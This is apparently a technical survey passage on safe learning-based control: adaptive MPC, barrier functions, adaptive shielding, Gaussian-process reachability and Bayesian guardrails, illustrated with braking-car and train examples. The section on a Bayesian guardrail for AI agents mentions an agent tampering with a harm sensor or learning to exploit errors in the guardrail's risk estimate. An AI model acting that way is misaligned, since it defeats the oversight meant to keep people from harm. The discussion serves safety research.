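The proof shows that after each step, the controller can reuse its previous plan by dropping the action it has just carried out and adding one step of the fixed feedback rule at the end. The actual state lies inside the tube because the tube allowed for the true θ and every possible disturbance. The old plan stayed within the limits for every θ in the old set, so it also does for the smaller new set. The added step is safe because the feedback rule keeps the system inside the rule's safe region. The controller can therefore always use this plan, though it may find a better one.

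µlearning simply assumed that the feasible models would always share a safe action. Lorenzen and colleagues can prove it because their feedback rule works for all the models from the beginning. For the car behind the cyclist, no such rule exists, since one model requires steering left and the other steering right. Their method would not apply to that problem, and an engineer would find this out at design time instead of on the road.

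The controller also keeps a single best estimate of θ, but uses it only to compare the performance of plans that are safe for the whole set. A bad estimate can therefore worsen performance without making the chosen plan unsafe.

Lorenzen and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a system with two state variables and three unknown numbers, each between −1 and 1. The controller planned ten steps ahead and kept within its limits, as the theorem predicts. Computing a plan took a median of 0.068 seconds. Adding a requirement that made the actions more informative raised the median to 0.10 seconds and the maximum to 0.19 seconds. They don't compare the controller's performance with that of one that keeps the original set, so the example doesn't show how much learning improved performance.

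#### Whether the set shrinks to a point

The safety guarantee holds even if the set never shrinks. For the set to shrink to the true value, the actions have to keep varying enough to reveal every unknown number, a condition called *persistent excitation*. Lorenzen and colleagues impose this as an additional requirement on the actions. In their simulation, the set then converged to a single point, but the system cycled continually instead of settling.

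The assumed error bound also has to be tight. Suppose the car repeatedly brakes from 20 m/s for half a second, the true B is 6, and the engineers assume errors of up to 0.6 m/s. If the real errors never exceed 0.4 m/s, the measured speed drop is always between 2.6 and 3.4 m/s. A reading of 3.4 rules out every B below 5.6, and a reading of 2.6 rules out every B above 6.4, so the range never becomes narrower than 5.6 to 6.4, however often the car repeats the test. If errors close to 0.6 m/s occur in both directions, the range eventually closes in on 6. The most extreme errors therefore narrow the range most, and the method cannot average errors out.

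Earlier convergence proofs also assumed that the computer keeps the exact set, however complicated it becomes. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves convergence with probability 1 for simplified sets of fixed complexity. It also derives lower bounds on the speed of convergence when engineers know the disturbance bound only inexactly or the measurements are noisy.

#### Values that drift

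B may change as the brakes warm up and the tyres wear, and an old measurement can then rule out the current true value. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2019) acknowledge in *Adaptive model predictive control for linear time varying MIMO systems* that their earlier method, built for constant dynamics, doesn't give the same guarantee when the dynamics change.

Lorenzen and colleagues solve this by widening the set after every update by the largest change that can occur in one step. If B can change by at most 0.1 m/s² in half a second, the car's range of 4.8 to 7.2 becomes 4.7 to 7.3 before the next measurement, though it never extends beyond the original 4 to 8. A plan must allow for more drift at later times, so for a point two seconds ahead the car must add 0.4 at each end. The guarantee on the limits still holds. In the simulation with drift, the set kept changing position, shape and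 size and no longer shrank to a point.

Everything above concerns linear systems. For nonlinear systems, many earlier methods required Θ to be a simple shape, such as a ball or hypercube. *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) allows general polytopes and ellipsoids.

### Barrier functions that adapt

Instead of planning several steps ahead, a controller can check how fast it is approaching the edge of its safe region. It does this with a *control barrier function* h, which is at least zero for states in the safe region and negative outside. In every state in that region, some action must satisfy

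dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall any further. If the controller always obeys this inequality, a system that starts in the safe region stays there, a property called forward invariance.

The braking car's margin, h = gap − v²/(2B), is such a function. With acceleration a, it changes at the rate −v(1 + a/B). At 17 m/s, with B = 6 m/s² and a gap of 42.75 m, the margin is 18.7 m. If α(h) = h, with time in seconds, the inequality allows the car to accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s². As the margin shrinks, the car must start to brake, and when the margin reaches zero it must brake fully.

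*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) describes how a controller can use this inequality as a *safety filter*, a kind of shield. If the action that a planner or learner proposes violates the inequality, a small optimisation replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the inequality.

The inequality depends on B, so it needs a correct model. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) adjusts an estimate of the unknown parameters during operation, but its basic condition is dh/dt ≥ 0, so the margin may never shrink. The braking car would have to brake fully from the start, no matter how far away the obstacle was. A modified version applies the condition only near the edge of the safe region. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) shows that this can make the controller switch rapidly back and forth, because the constraint keeps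 turning on and off.

#### A margin that depends on the remaining uncertainty

Lopez and colleagues let h fall again, but keep it away from zero by a margin. For one unknown parameter, their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −α(h − e²/(2γ))

where e is the largest possible error in the parameter estimate and γ sets how fast the estimate changes. They assume that the unknown parameters enter the equations linearly and lie in a known convex set. A convex set contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

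In their proof, they subtract from h a term for the current error in the estimate. They choose the rule for changing the estimate so that the unknown error cancels out of the rate of change of this difference. The rule moves the estimate in the direction that makes h appear to fall faster, which makes the controller more cautious, but it isn't designed to find the true value. A larger γ would reduce the margin, but Lopez and colleagues warn that very fast adaptation is known to cause problems in practice.

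They prefer to reduce e with set-membership learning, which keeps only the parameter values that explain the state's measured rate of change to within a bound D. The margin depends on e², so if a parameter's range shrinks from 4–8 to 4.8–7.2, its width falls from 4 to 2.4 and the margin falls by 64%.

Lopez and colleagues prove that the system stays safe while the range narrows. The computer can calculate the new range outside the control loop. If a result is late, the controller keeps using the old, wider range until it arrives. This avoids the delay that occurs when a model update requires a new safety proof.

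Lopez and colleagues describe D as a bound on disturbance or noise, but also as a tuning parameter for how conservative the method should be. An engineer who lowers D to improve performance may exclude the true value, and the safety theorem then no longer applies. They also argue that the margin eventually disappears because the uncertainty never grows. This doesn't follow, since a quantity that never grows can level off above zero.

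Their simulations illustrate this. In the first, an aircraft flies a half loop with two unknown aerodynamic parameters and must not exceed a pitch rate of 50 degrees per second. Learning narrowed the parameter ranges by 63.0% and 90.5%, which by the formula cuts the margin by about 99%. The aircraft reached 97.9% of the permitted pitch rate. In the second, the aircraft followed a gentle up-and-down motion, which revealed less about one of the parameters, and the ranges narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3%. The controller stayed within the limits in both simulations.

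#### A physical test in turbulent wind

Lopez and colleagues left external disturbances to future work. *Neural Barriers* (2026) tests controllers against one such disturbance, wind turbulence, in physical experiments with obstacles. It compares its own controller with two others that use high-order barrier functions, which can handle limits on quantities that an action affects only indirectly, as acceleration affects position. One is robust but doesn't adapt, and the other is a high-order form of the robust adaptive method.

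The robust controller kept farther from the obstacles than the new one did. Compared with the robust adaptive controller, the new controller significantly reduced the negative values of h and brought the lowest close to zero, which implies that the robust adaptive controller had clearly left its safe region. The likely reason is that turbulence keeps changing. The theorem is about unknown constants, so this result doesn't contradict it.

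The new controller uses a neural network to predict the difference between the modelled and the actual motion. In the online version the network learns during the experiment, and in another it trains beforehand. The online version adapted quickly to the wind, and a warm start made it steadier at the beginning. The results are encouraging, but a lowest value of h "close to 0" in an experiment doesn't prove that h can never become negative.

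### Choosing experiments that are safe for every remaining model

The controllers of Lorenzen and colleagues and of Lopez and colleagues learn mainly from data that their tasks happen to produce. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, choose each experiment so that it is safe for every system still possible. In their simplest case, the unknown system is

x_next = M·x

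where x has n components and M is an unknown n × n matrix. The system has no control input, or a fixed controller is already part of it. The experimenter picks a starting state and observes the next one, and both must lie in a given safe region. Ahmadi and colleagues assume exact measurements and a known initial set of matrices that contains the true one. Both that set and the safe region are defined by linear inequalities.

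After each experiment, the algorithm keeps the matrices that reproduce every result so far. It then considers the starting states from which *all* remaining matrices lead back into the safe region, and looks for the one that minimizes a chosen objective, such as the difficulty of putting the system in that state. Duality again turns the condition on infinitely many matrices into a single linear program.

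A two-dimensional example from the paper shows why the order of experiments matters. Both components of the state must stay between 1 and 3. The matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), with a and d between 1 and 2, and b and c between 0 and 1. At first, only the starting state (1, 1) is safe, because if either component were larger, some possible matrix would push the result above 3.

The real system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The first component gives a + b = 1, which is possible only if a = 1 and b = 0. The second gives c + d = 2, so c can still be anything from 0 to 1. The starting state (2, 1) was unsafe before this experiment because the first component of its result could have been 5. With the remaining matrices, the result is (2, 2 + c), which is within the limits for every possible c. The real system moves from (2, 1) to (2, 3), so c = 1 and d = 1, and the experimenter knows the whole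 matrix. An experimenter who fixed the experiments in advance could safely have done nothing but repeat (1, 1), which would never have revealed c.

#### At most n experiments, or a proof that learning is impossible

Ahmadi and colleagues prove that their algorithm either finds the true matrix in at most n experiments or shows that no method could find it safely. In a linear system, an experiment adds information only if its starting state is not a linear combination of earlier ones. If the cheapest safe starting state is such a combination, the algorithm shifts it slightly towards a safe one that is not. The results from n linearly independent starting states determine the matrix.

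If every safe start is a combination of earlier ones, further safe experiments cannot reveal anything new. The set of safe starts then stops growing, and the algorithm reports that safe learning is impossible. With such a proof, the delivery robot's designers would have known that no safe trip could show whether the footbridge holds.

Learning safely often requires no additional experiments. If the true matrix lies in the interior of the initial set, even a method that ignored safety would need n experiments.

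The team tested the algorithm on 100 random systems with four components, where each entry of the matrix could be anything from −4 to 4. It found the true matrix in four experiments every time, as the theorem guarantees. Lower costs are better, and the reported costs are negative because the paper leaves out a constant that would make them positive. The algorithm's total cost averaged −1.22, compared with −0.77 for a method that chose all four starts in advance, so using each result to choose the next experiment helped. Its cost was still well above a lower bound calculated with knowledge of the true matrix, which averaged −3.18 and may not be achievable.

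#### Safety beyond the next step

Safety for one step is a weak requirement because a car that has not yet hit an obstacle may already be too close to stop. One-step experiments make sense only if the experimenter can stop or reset the system after each step.

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore also study longer experiments. If the system must stay safe for two steps, about n/2 experiments are enough for almost all matrices, because each experiment gives two results. If it must stay safe forever, one experiment is usually enough, but every matrix in the initial set must be stable, meaning that the state decays toward zero over time. Even for a known matrix, deciding whether a given starting state is safe forever is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The researchers instead compute a smaller set of starting states that are certain to be safe.

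They can also handle bounded measurement noise, and they still find the exact set of safe starts for one-step experiments. But n noisy experiments leave a range of matrices rather than a single one, just as the speedometer left a range for B, and every later experiment must be safe for all of them.

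## Updating beliefs from noisy data with a stated probability of safety

Set-membership learning needs a hard limit on every measurement error, and many sensors have no such limit. Engineers often describe sensor errors with a normal distribution, in which large errors are rare but always possible. Suppose the braking car's speedometer has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. The limit of 0.6 m/s from the previous section is then three standard deviations, and 0.27% of errors exceed it. Over 1,000 readings, there is a 93% chance of at least one error above the limit, which is enough to permanently remove the true braking strength from the set.

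With such noise, data can make a model unlikely but cannot rule it out. Suppose the car brakes for half a second and measures a speed drop of 3 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. B = 6 m/s² predicts exactly this drop. B = 4 m/s² predicts a drop of 2 m/s, which makes the reading about seven times less likely but still possible. If the controller lets the car accelerate on this evidence, there is some risk of a crash. The guarantee therefore becomes "safe with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is the risk the designers tolerate.

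In return, the car can average out its errors, which a bounded-error method cannot do. The average of n independent readings has a standard deviation √n times smaller than that of a single reading, so averaging 100 readings makes the uncertainty ten times smaller.

### An error budget for repeated updates

Each time the car computes a new bound on B, that bound may be wrong. Suppose the car computes 1,000 bounds, each with a 1% chance of error. By the union bound, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. Here the sum is 10, which is useless as a limit because a probability never exceeds 1. Even an exact calculation gives a 99.996% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent.

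The remedy is to treat δ as a budget and give each test a share of it. One common choice gives test number k the share

6δ/(π²k²)

Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares add up to exactly δ, however long the car drives. With δ = 1%, the first test gets 0.61% and the thousandth gets 0.0000006%. A smaller share requires a wider safety margin, but with normal noise the margin grows only from 2.5 standard deviations at the first test to 5.7 at the thousandth, while averaging 1,000 readings makes the standard deviation about 32 times smaller. The union bound also holds when the tests are not independent.

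### Adaptive shielding

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu, Platzer and Laurent) combines an error budget with safety proofs in differential dynamic logic. The resulting shield starts out strict and loosens as measurements come in.

#### A proof with open parameters

For the braking car, the proof would keep B as a symbol and add a second one, L, for a lower bound on B. The equations of motion contain B, which the controller doesn't know. The controller and the invariant contain only L:

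gap > v²/(2L)

The proof assumes that L ≤ B, so it holds for any braking strength B and any known lower bound L on it. When measurements justify raising L from 4 to 5.4, the gap the invariant requires at 20 m/s falls from 50 m to 37 m, and no new proof is needed.

Besides the usual proofs about the invariant, the engineer must show that tightening a bound can only make the invariant easier to satisfy. Otherwise, learning something could turn a safe state into an unsafe one. Another proof shows that the controller has an action available whenever the invariant holds.

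An error in one of the paper's examples shows why these proofs are needed. A train's commanded acceleration u produces the actual acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown, and the controller knows a lower and an upper bound on θ. As printed, the guard multiplies u by the upper bound even when u is negative, which overstates the effect of gentle braking. Suppose θ is 0.5, its bounds are 0.5 and 1, and φ is known to be zero. Full braking at a commanded 6 m/s² then guarantees only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, 67 m from the end of its permitted track, the train satisfies the invariant, which requires 66.7 m. The guard lets it brake at a commanded 3 m/s² for half a second because the loss of speed, calculated with the upper bound, is 1.5 m/s. The train actually loses 0.75 m/s, which leaves it with 57.2 m when it needs 61.8 m to stop. The proof that each round preserves the invariant would fail for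 this guard. Using the lower bound whenever u is negative corrects the error, and none of the paper's case studies depend on the faulty guard.

The unknown can also be a whole function. On a track of unknown slope, gravity adds an acceleration f(x) at position x. The engineers state a maximum F for f and a limit k on how much f can change per metre. Suppose F is 3 m/s², k is 0.0025 m/s² per metre and the brakes provide 4 m/s². Without measurements, the engineers can rely on only 1 m/s² of deceleration, so the train needs 450 m to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements show that f is at most 0.5 m/s² at the train's current position, then f cannexceed 0.5 + 0.0025 × 450 = 1.625 m/s² anywhere in those 450 m. The engineers can then rely on 2.375 m/s², which stops the train within 190 m.

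#### From measurements to bounds

The engineer also writes an *inference strategy*, a list of permitted ways to compute a bound, and proves each of them valid. On the sloping track, F is always a valid bound. The train can also reuse an old bound from position xᵢ by adding k|x − xᵢ| for the distance travelled since. Finally, it can combine noisy measurements ωᵢ into the bound

Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + zσ√(Σ λᵢ²)

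The weights λᵢ add up to one, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z is chosen so that a normal error exceeds z standard deviations with probability ε. The bound is wrong with probability at most ε, so the shield subtracts ε from the budget. If too little budget remains, the shield skips the update and keeps its current bounds. A train that has used up its budget can keep driving indefinitely with the same guarantee, but the shield stops loosening its restrictions.

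The best weights depend on the track and the sensor. In one experiment, σ is 1 m/s² and k is 0.00001 per metre. With ε = 10⁻⁷, a single reading needs a margin of 5.2 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver, while 100 readings with equal weights need only 0.52 m/s². The track is so smooth that how far back a reading was taken hardly matters. In another experiment, σ is 0.001 m/s² and k is 0.002 per metre. One reading is precise enough, but a reading taken 100 m back adds 0.2 m/s² to the bound, so the train should rely on its latest one.

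An *inference policy* chooses the weights and how much of the budget to use. It can be a neural network trained together with the controller, because a poor choice wastes budget but cannot make a bound invalid. This holds only if the policy has no access to the measured values, though it can use where and when the train took the measurements. Otherwise it could pick the most favourable of 100 readings and ignore the rest. The shield also uses each measurement in at most one control cycle. The train's next position depends on the bounds just computed, so it carries information about the measurements behind them. If measurements were reused, a policy could use that information to select favourable ones indirectly.

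#### The guarantee and the noise model

By the main theorem, if the train starts with valid bounds in a state that satisfies the invariant, and its environment fits the specification, it stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the total budget for the whole run. When a learner trains over many episodes, Feng and colleagues multiply the budget per episode by the number of episodes.

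The specification includes the noise, which must be independent between readings and have a known distribution. This is a strong assumption, since Aljalbout and colleagues describe real sensor noise as correlated over time. If each pair of 100 readings has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average is 0.33σ instead of 0.1σ, and the margin meant to fail once in ten million cases fails in about 6% of them.

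#### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues trained a reinforcement learner without a shield, with an adaptive shield, and with a fixed shield that ignored new measurements. The table gives averages over three runs, where return is the total reward in an episode after training. No learner with either shield ever crashed.

| Case study | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
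|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

The fixed shield uses the same kind of proof but keeps its initial bounds, so the difference in return between the two shields measures how much learning adds. Fulton and Platzer's test of µlearning did not include this comparison.

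In the first case study, the size of the margin depends heavily on how the noise is bounded. The sensor's error is uniformly distributed between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², and each update combines about 20 readings and uses roughly 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the budget. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, requires a margin of more than 70 m/s². With that margin, the adaptive shield did no better than the fixed one. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the limits of the noise, requires about 0.37 m/s². Because the error never exceeds 0.3 m/s², the bounded-error approach would have given a tighter margin with certainty and without using any of the budget.

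The experiments on the varied tracks also tested two fixed rules for using the budget. Combining readings at every step gave a return of 9.6 with the precise sensor but 6.4 with the noisy one. Waiting 20 steps gave 8.5 and 8.7, respectively. The learned policy had a return of 9.1 with both sensors, so it adapted well, though it didn't quite match the best rule for the precise sensor.

A robot has to cross a river at night by a bridge whose position it doesn't know. It can see the bridge only from within 5 m and with its lamp on, and the lamp uses energy. With the fixed shield, the robot never crossed. With the adaptive shield, it learned from the reward alone to experiment actively, approaching the river, switching on the lamp and following the bank until it found the bridge.

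In the aircraft study, the other pilot may not be following the rules of the collision avoidance system. The aircraft checks this using a radio call and an analysis of the other aircraft's path, each of which wrongly indicates compliance with probability 10⁻⁴. Neither alone meets the risk limit of 10⁻⁷, but the probability that both are wrong is 10⁻⁸ if their errors are independent. If misidentifying an aircraft could cause both errors, that probability might be close to 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the limit.

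Larger budgets improved performance but carried some risk. In the aircraft study, raising the budget from 10⁻⁹ to 0.1 per episode increased the return from 6.0 to 10.1, with still no crashes. With the noisy train sensor, a budget of 0.1 led to 124 crashes in training, while budgets of 10⁻⁵ or less led to none.

The shield added at most 15% to the training time. The case studies required 32 proofs. Of these, 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced KeYmaera X user could finish each of the other five in under an hour.

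### Learned disturbance bounds

The train's engineers must know F and k before it departs. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, instead infer the unknown part of the motion from data. They call this part the disturbance d(x) and assume it depends only on the state x.

They model d as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of states are jointly normal. A function called the kernel, c(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two states and so determines how much a measurement at one reveals about the other. If the prior has mean zero and variance s², a reading y at state x₁ with noise variance σ² changes the distribution at x to

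mean = c(x, x₁)·y/(s² + σ²), variance = s² − c(x, x₁)²/(s² + σ²)

With s = 1 and σ = 0.5, the standard deviation at x₁ falls from 1 to 0.45. At a distant state whose covariance with x₁ is 0.1, it falls only to 0.996. At every state, the controller then assumes that d lies within z standard deviations of the mean, where z = 1.96 gives a probability p of 95%.

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* turns these intervals into a safe region. It models control as a game between the controller, which keeps the vehicle away from forbidden states, and the disturbance, which pushes the vehicle toward them and may take any value in the interval for the current state. The value V(x) is the smallest distance to the forbidden states that the vehicle will reach from state x if both act optimally. A computer finds V by solving a partial differential equation on a grid. A learner may do anything while V is positive,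 and a safe policy takes over when V reaches zero. For the braking car, V reaches zero where the gap equals the stopping distance under the worst disturbance.

#### What the confidence level covers

The probability p applies to each state separately. If p is 95%, the chance that the intervals are right at 25 unrelated states is only 28%. But Fisac and colleagues prove that it is enough for the intervals to be right at every state where V has one particular value between zero and its current value. The vehicle would have to pass through one of those states to leave the safe region, and the safe policy can stop it there.

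Even this weaker condition involves infinitely many states, and the numerical methods Fisac and colleagues cite can handle only about 25 at once, so the researchers also offer a local check. As new readings arrive, the controller recomputes the probability that the interval is right at the current state, and the safe policy takes over if that probability drops below a threshold. The check is fast, but the researchers describe it as a heuristic for keeping the vehicle out of unexplored, possibly unsafe regions. The threshold also limits only the risk at a single takeover, not the combined risk over a long flight, which may involve many takeovers.

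A test of the method used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which had to stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. It started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to fly without crashing. A fan that the model didn't include was then switched on. With the local check, the drone retreated from the disturbed air, but without it, the same disturbance could drive the drone into the ground.

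The confidence level depends on the assumption that d is a typical function for the kernel, whose settings the method fits to the same data. Between fits, the width of an interval depends on where the drone took its readings but not on their values, so a surprising reading shifts the interval without widening it. Feng and colleagues object that assumptions like the one about d are nearly impossible to validate experimentally. By contrast, a surveyor can check a limit on a track's slope.

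Large uncertainty may also leave a controller with no permitted action. *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty* (Castaneda Garcia-Rozas, 2023) combines Gaussian processes with control barrier functions and analyses when this happens. The system checks whether it has enough data to stay safe or needs new measurements first. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which relies on a record of past prediction errors instead of a kernel. If new errors come from the same source as the recorded ones, a limit that covered 99% of the old errors will cover about 99% of the new ones.

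### Finite-state models with unknown probabilities

Many verification tools work with a *Markov decision process*, a model in which taking an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies controllers that face several possible tables of these probabilities. One table describes the real environment, but the controller doesn't know which, so it needs a single strategy that works for all of them.

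Suppose that pressing the brake slows a car by one step with probability 0.9 on a dry road and 0.6 on a wet one, and otherwise has no effect. After nine successes in ten attempts, the evidence favours a dry road by a factor of

(0.9/0.6)⁹ × (0.1/0.4) ≈ 9.6

but a wet road remains possible, however often the car brakes. Only an outcome that has probability zero in one of the tables can refute it.

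If the car must avoid a crash with probability exactly 1, the controller has to rule out any action that *could* lead to a crash in an environment that is still possible, however small the probability. It therefore acts much like µlearning. A slightly weaker requirement lets it use statistical evidence. Suppose a robot must leave a room by the left door in one environment and by the right door in the other, and the wrong door leads to a fall. If it can test the floor as often as it likes, it can make its risk of error arbitrarily small, but never zero. The *value* of a problem is the highest probability of success that strategies can guarantee, or approach, in every environment. Here the value is 1, although no strategy attains it. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) studies the value for a general class of goals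 on endless runs, such as returning to a charger again and again.

*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) considers two cases, one where each environment has a known prior probability and a stricter one where a strategy must succeed in every environment. The two can give very different results. If accelerating is always safe on a dry road and safe half the time on a wet one, and 99% of roads are dry, the average probability of safety is 99.5%, but on a wet road it is still 50%. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) extends the problem to controllers that cannot observe the full state and have a limited number of steps.

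#### Intervals instead of a list

When engineers cannot list the possible tables, they can estimate an interval for each probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency observed in n independent attempts lies within

√(ln(2/ε)/(2n))

of the true probability, except with probability ε. Suppose a model has 50 unknown probabilities and δ is 1%, so each interval gets a share of 0.02%. After 1,000 attempts, the inequality gives a margin of 0.068, so an observed frequency of 0.90 means a true probability between about 0.83 and 0.97. If the controller recomputes the intervals after every drive, it has to divide δ further.

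The controller then assumes that every probability takes the worst value in its interval, and chooses the action with the best result under that assumption. The intervals are often wider than necessary when accidents are rare. If an action has never caused a crash in 1,000 attempts, Hoeffding's inequality still allows a crash probability of 6.8%, while an exact calculation for this case gives an upper limit of 0.85%.

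*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen et al., 2022) updates its intervals with a Bayesian rule and can compute a cautious policy from them at any time. An interval can move when new data contradict it, so the method can follow a changing environment. However, the updated intervals depend on the designers' initial intervals and the weight the designers give them, so they lack the guaranteed error rate of Hoeffding's intervals.

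### A Bayesian bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes. The guardrail has a possibly infinite list of theories about the world. Each theory has a prior probability and predicts how likely an action is to cause harm. As data arrive, the guardrail uses Bayes' rule to multiply each theory's probability by the likelihood of the data under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

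Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic plausible theory to predict harm. Averaging the theories' predictions could be dangerous, because the true theory may be in the minority. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it. With posteriors of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% and α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the top two theories. The 4% theory is excluded because 4/99 is about 0.04, which is less than α.

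Their main result is that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is on the shortlist at *every* moment. The highest harm probability on the shortlist is then an upper limit on the real one.

The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. New data never increase W on average. If a positive quantity has this property, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a δ chance of multiplying by 1/δ, buying the share and waiting to sell at that price would be profitable on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. This bound covers all times at once, so the guardrail doesn't need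 to divide δ among its updates.

In the braking car example, B = 4, 6 and 8 each have a prior probability of 1/3. With δ = 1%, α must be below 0.0033, so this example uses 0.003. Suppose the car brakes repeatedly for half a second and measures a drop in speed of 3 m/s each time, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. After two readings, B = 4 has a posterior of 1.8% and stays on the shortlist. After three, its posterior is 0.25%, which is below α, so it leaves the shortlist and no longer prevents the car from accelerating. µlearning, which assumes exact measurements, discarded B = 4 after one reading. If later readings are lower, B = 4 returns to the shortlist.

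#### The price of a small prior

The designers don't know which theory is true, so they must set α low enough for any theory that could be true. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸. The shortlist then keeps very unlikely theories, and any one of them can block an action. If the prior assigns the true theory zero probability, no positive α is small enough.

An experiment with 1,024 equally likely theories shows the effect of α. In each episode, an agent chose up to 25 times among ten actions with random rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. For large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true probability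 of harm was 50%.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent frequent deaths when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Twenty-five actions in a row at that limit would kill the agent with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵ = 93%. The theorem limits the error in each action's estimated risk, but risk still accumulates over successive actions, so the designers also need to limit the total risk.

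#### What remains uncomputed

In the experiment, a computer could check all 1,024 theories. But for a realistic set of theories, nobody knows how to compute the posterior probabilities exactly or find the most pessimistic plausible theory in the time available for a decision. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both, but the theorem doesn't cover these networks' errors. They also don't give an upper limit on how much useful activity the guardrail would block.

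Harm may be hard to observe directly. Under one theory, the data record harm when it occurs, and under another, they record whatever a sensor reports. The two theories make identical predictions as long as the sensor works, so no amount of data from a working sensor can distinguish them. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay on the shortlist. The guardrail can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor, if the first theory counts tampering as harmful. An approximate guardrail may not block it, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

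## Learned neural models and policies

The adaptive shield needs equations with a few unknown symbols. When engineers have no such equations, they can train a *neural network* to predict the next state from the current state and action. A neural network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum z, often max(0, z). Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match recorded data.

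The network is a formula with thousands or millions of weights, none of which stands for a mass or a braking strength, so an engineer cannot find an invariant by reading it. A program can pass intervals through the network layer by layer to bound its output, but the bounds are often far too wide because the calculation treats repeated uses of a quantity as independent. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although x − x is always zero. A safety check applies the network once per time step, so the excess accumulates. If each step doubles the width of the interval, ten steps multiply it by 1,024.

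More computing power would help with that, but not with the network's error away from its training data. Suppose all the recordings show braking at speeds up to 20 m/s, and half a second of braking always takes off 3 m/s. One network that fits these data predicts a drop of 3 at every speed. Another predicts

3 + 0.1 · max(0, v − 20)

The two agree on every recording, but at 30 m/s the second predicts a drop of 4 m/s, as if B were 8 m/s² instead of 6. If a car braking from 30 m/s relied on the second for every half second of braking, its predicted stopping distance would be about 67 m, but it would need 75 m. A learner that plans with the network may even choose actions because of such errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, notes that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model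 predicts too optimistically.

### Simpler models with an error bound

The usual remedy is to fit a model simple enough to analyse, bound its error, compute every state the system could reach under that model, and put a shield in front of the learner. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, repeat most of this work before every action. Their method, SPICE, approximates the learned model near the current state x and the proposed action u by

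x_next = M·x + N·u + c + Δ

where each component of the unknown error Δ lies between −ε and ε. SPICE then works backwards from the safety property. The *weakest precondition* of a property is the least restrictive condition on the current state and actions that guarantees the property afterwards. For a linear model, finding it takes only substitution, with the worst value inserted for each error.

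In the paper's example, a car must keep its speed at or below 1. It is moving at 0.9, an action a changes the speed by 0.1a, and each step adds an error of up to 0.01. The next two steps are safe if

0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

If the learner proposes a₀ = 1, the shield picks the closest value for which some second action satisfies both inequalities. Anderson and colleagues give this value as 0.8, which is correct if the car cannot slow down in the second step. If it can, a₀ = 0.9 is also safe when followed by a₁ = −0.1.

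Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on ten simulated control tasks with a five-step lookahead. The method is meant to work with neural models too, but their implementation learned a piecewise linear one. They compared SPICE with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which uses no model and limits violations only on average, and with a neural "critic" that learns to predict which actions will lead to a violation. The table gives the number of safety violations during training.

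| Task | CPO | Neural critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
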